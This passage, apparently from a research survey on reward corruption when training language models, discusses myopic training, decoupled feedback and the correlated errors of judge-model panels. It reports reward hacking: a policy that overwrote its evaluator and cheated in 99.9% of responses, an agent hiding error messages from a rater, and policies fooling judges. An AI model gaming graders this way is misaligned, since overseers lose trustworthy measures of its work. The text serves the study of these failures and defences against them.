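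In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a version of this approach for language models. Each step receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later, and rewards from later steps do not count towards earlier ones. In one of their experiments, a model first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. The model can benefit from writing tests that are too easy under ordinary training, but MONA bases the reward for the tests only on the overseer's judgment of them.

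The protection depends on how much the agent can do in a single step. Uesato and colleagues warn that a single high-level instruction can start a long sequence of movements that includes tampering. Language models often receive one score for a whole response or trajectory. In that case, training is already myopic in the formal sense, but this provides no protection.

Myopic training also makes the evaluator's job harder, because it requires predicting an action's consequences instead of observing them. With decoupling, the agent may never take the action. The evaluator should also consider what the agent is likely to do next. In the earlier example of a road along a cliff, the right choice depends on how well the car drives, which changes during training. Uesato and colleagues avoided these difficulties by using a simulated evaluator, which could give millions of accurate scores.

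### Errors in judging the response itself

Decoupling fails if the corruption depends on the query. Let the evaluator overrate response $k$ by $b(k)$, in addition to any corruption $c_{s'}$ from the action taken. The expected update is then

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta] + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[b]$$

The $c_{s'}$ term has dropped out, but the bias remains, as in ordinary training. In the shortcut example, an evaluator that reads a shortcut accepts it whether or not the agent has acted on it, so the shortcut still spreads.

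Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it raises the observed score specifically for queries about that action. They suspect that decoupling could still work if such actions are rare enough at each step, because the agent would seldom take the action and query it at the same time. That argument applies only when the agent has to carry out an action to corrupt its score, so it does not cover a misleading text, which can fool the evaluator as soon as the evaluator reads it.

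Separation is therefore most useful against tampering with the scoring channel. If a coding agent can overwrite the tests that grade it, a developer can run the agent's program against a clean copy of the tests. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy could overwrite its evaluator. Its first attempts to cheat failed and it stopped trying for a while, but it later succeeded. By the end, it cheated in 99.9% of its responses and solved only 1.2% of problems. In another study, securing the graders of tool-using agents reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success rate.

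Judging an agent's proposed commands only partly solves the problem of hidden evidence. When a rater saw only the log of a software installation, the agent could get a better rating by discarding error messages. A rater who judges the proposed command instead can see the instruction that discards them, but must understand what it does. This rater also loses any information the log would have given about the result.

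### Estimating error rates from agreement

When a response misleads one evaluator, a developer can ask another. If the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated, the developer can estimate their error rates from their pattern of agreement, without gold labels. Statisticians call this latent-class analysis because the true class of each case, good or bad, is never observed.

Hui and Walter published a well-known version for medical tests in 1980. Two tests examine everyone in two groups, and the disease is more common in one group than in the other. For AI feedback, this could mean two evaluators and two sets of questions, one easier than the other. The method makes two assumptions. Each evaluator must have the same error rates in both groups, and the evaluators' errors must be independent once we know whether a response is good. If $\pi_g$ is the share of good responses in group $g$, the chance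 that both evaluators accept a response is then

$$P_g(\text{both accept}) = \pi_g\,(1-\rho_{-,1})(1-\rho_{-,2}) + (1-\pi_g)\,\rho_{+,1}\,\rho_{+,2}$$

Similar equations hold for the other combinations of verdicts. Each group has four combinations, whose shares sum to one, so each group provides three independent numbers, for six in total. There are also six unknowns, four error rates and two shares of good responses, so the developer can solve for all of them. With three evaluators, one group is enough, since it provides seven numbers for seven unknowns.

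The equations always have a second solution, in which good and bad are swapped and each evaluator is usually wrong. The developer has to rule this out by assuming that the evaluators are better than chance. Everitt and colleagues used a similar swap to prove that an agent cannot learn from corrupt rewards alone.

The most important comparison in training is between responses from an old policy and responses from a new one. The assumption of equal error rates does not hold for this comparison, because action-dependent error makes the rates differ between the two groups.

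Independence is just as important, because it links agreement to accuracy. If the errors are independent, the covariance between two evaluators' verdicts is

$$\text{Cov}(\hat r_1, \hat r_2) = J_1 J_2\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Evaluators with a high Youden index therefore tend to agree, but shared mistakes also produce agreement, which the method counts as accuracy. Suppose three evaluators judge the policy from the shortcut example at step 46, when half of its responses are shortcuts. All three judge honest attempts correctly and accept every shortcut. Because they agree on every response, the method estimates that they make no mistakes and that 75% of responses are good. In fact, 25% are good and each evaluator's $J$ is 0.33.

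### Nine judges with two effective votes

Real judge models share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer for each of 1,000 items. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then $k$ judges carry about as much information as

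$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ votes. More judges with the same correlation could never be worth more than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The figure was between 2.0 and 2.5 on two similar datasets and on a task of choosing the better of two responses.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel's majority vote was also no better than its best member:

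| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli calculates that the panel would have reached about 94% on MNLI if its judges' errors had been independent. Differences in difficulty between items explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty. Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which the annotators disagreed most, so some of the rest may reflect reasonable readings that the judges shared, rather than errors. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also older than today's best.

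Better ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene latent-class method, which alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A method that models the correlations between judges did better in a separate study. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either kind of aggregation in reinforcement learning.

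The theorem on decoupled feedback shows why a larger panel is not enough. Its majority-vote argument applies to evaluators as well as to states: the majority of more than $2q$ evaluators is right if at most $q$ of them are wrong about the response. A panel of nine judges therefore reaches the right verdict even if four are wrong. On MNLI, the majority vote was wrong on 28% of items, so at least five judges must have been wrong on each of those. The theorem treats $q$ as fixed, so adding evaluators eventually satisfies the condition. But when evaluators share a weakness, $q$ grows with the panel. If a response fools all $n$ evaluators, then $q = n$, and the condition $n > 2q$ fails for a panel of any size.

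### Panels and training

A panel can still protect against weaknesses that its members do not share. If each of three judges accepts a different kind of shortcut, no shortcut gets a majority. But training reinforces whatever the panel accepts, so responses that exploit a shared weakness can become common even if they are rare at first.

Liu and colleagues provide evidence that policies find such shared weaknesses. In their study, mentioned earlier, policies trained against reasoning judges also fooled the gold judge. One of these policies trained against a judge with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. The policy's outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which grades the creative-writing benchmark and had no part in the training. The gold judge's instructions already included a rule meant to prevent such outputs.

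The three judges were related, however. The small judge had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and may have inherited its weaknesses. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The experiment shows that adding a larger or newer judge may not expose the problem, but it provides less evidence about unrelated judges.

Judges can also share an error because they use the same criteria. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, described earlier, a stronger judge made fewer mistakes in applying a list of criteria. But Gupta and Joshi point out that when judges compared the answers without the list, they preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% of questions. Adding more judges with the same list would not have revealed this preference.

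Evaluators of different kinds are more likely to make different mistakes, but the developer still has to decide how to combine them. The next table combines the rule-based checker and the judge model from the earlier MATH-500 example, assuming that their errors are independent:

| Accept a response if | False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts it | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
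| The judge model accepts it | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Either one accepts it | 33.6% | 1.7% | 0.65 |
| Both accept it | 0% | 24.9% | 0.75 |

Neither combination has a higher $J$ than the checker alone. Accepting a response when either evaluator accepts it lets the policy exploit the weaknesses of both. Requiring both to accept it limits the policy to exploiting the weaknesses they share, but rejects more correct answers. Since false positives that the policy can trigger do the most harm in training, a developer may reasonably accept a lower $J$ to avoid them.

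A formal proof checker can serve as an evaluator with very different weaknesses from a language model's. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the policy's most common answer to a mathematics question only if a program can verify a formal proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. The checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so the method can still reward a wrong answer if the question was translated into that statement incorrectly.
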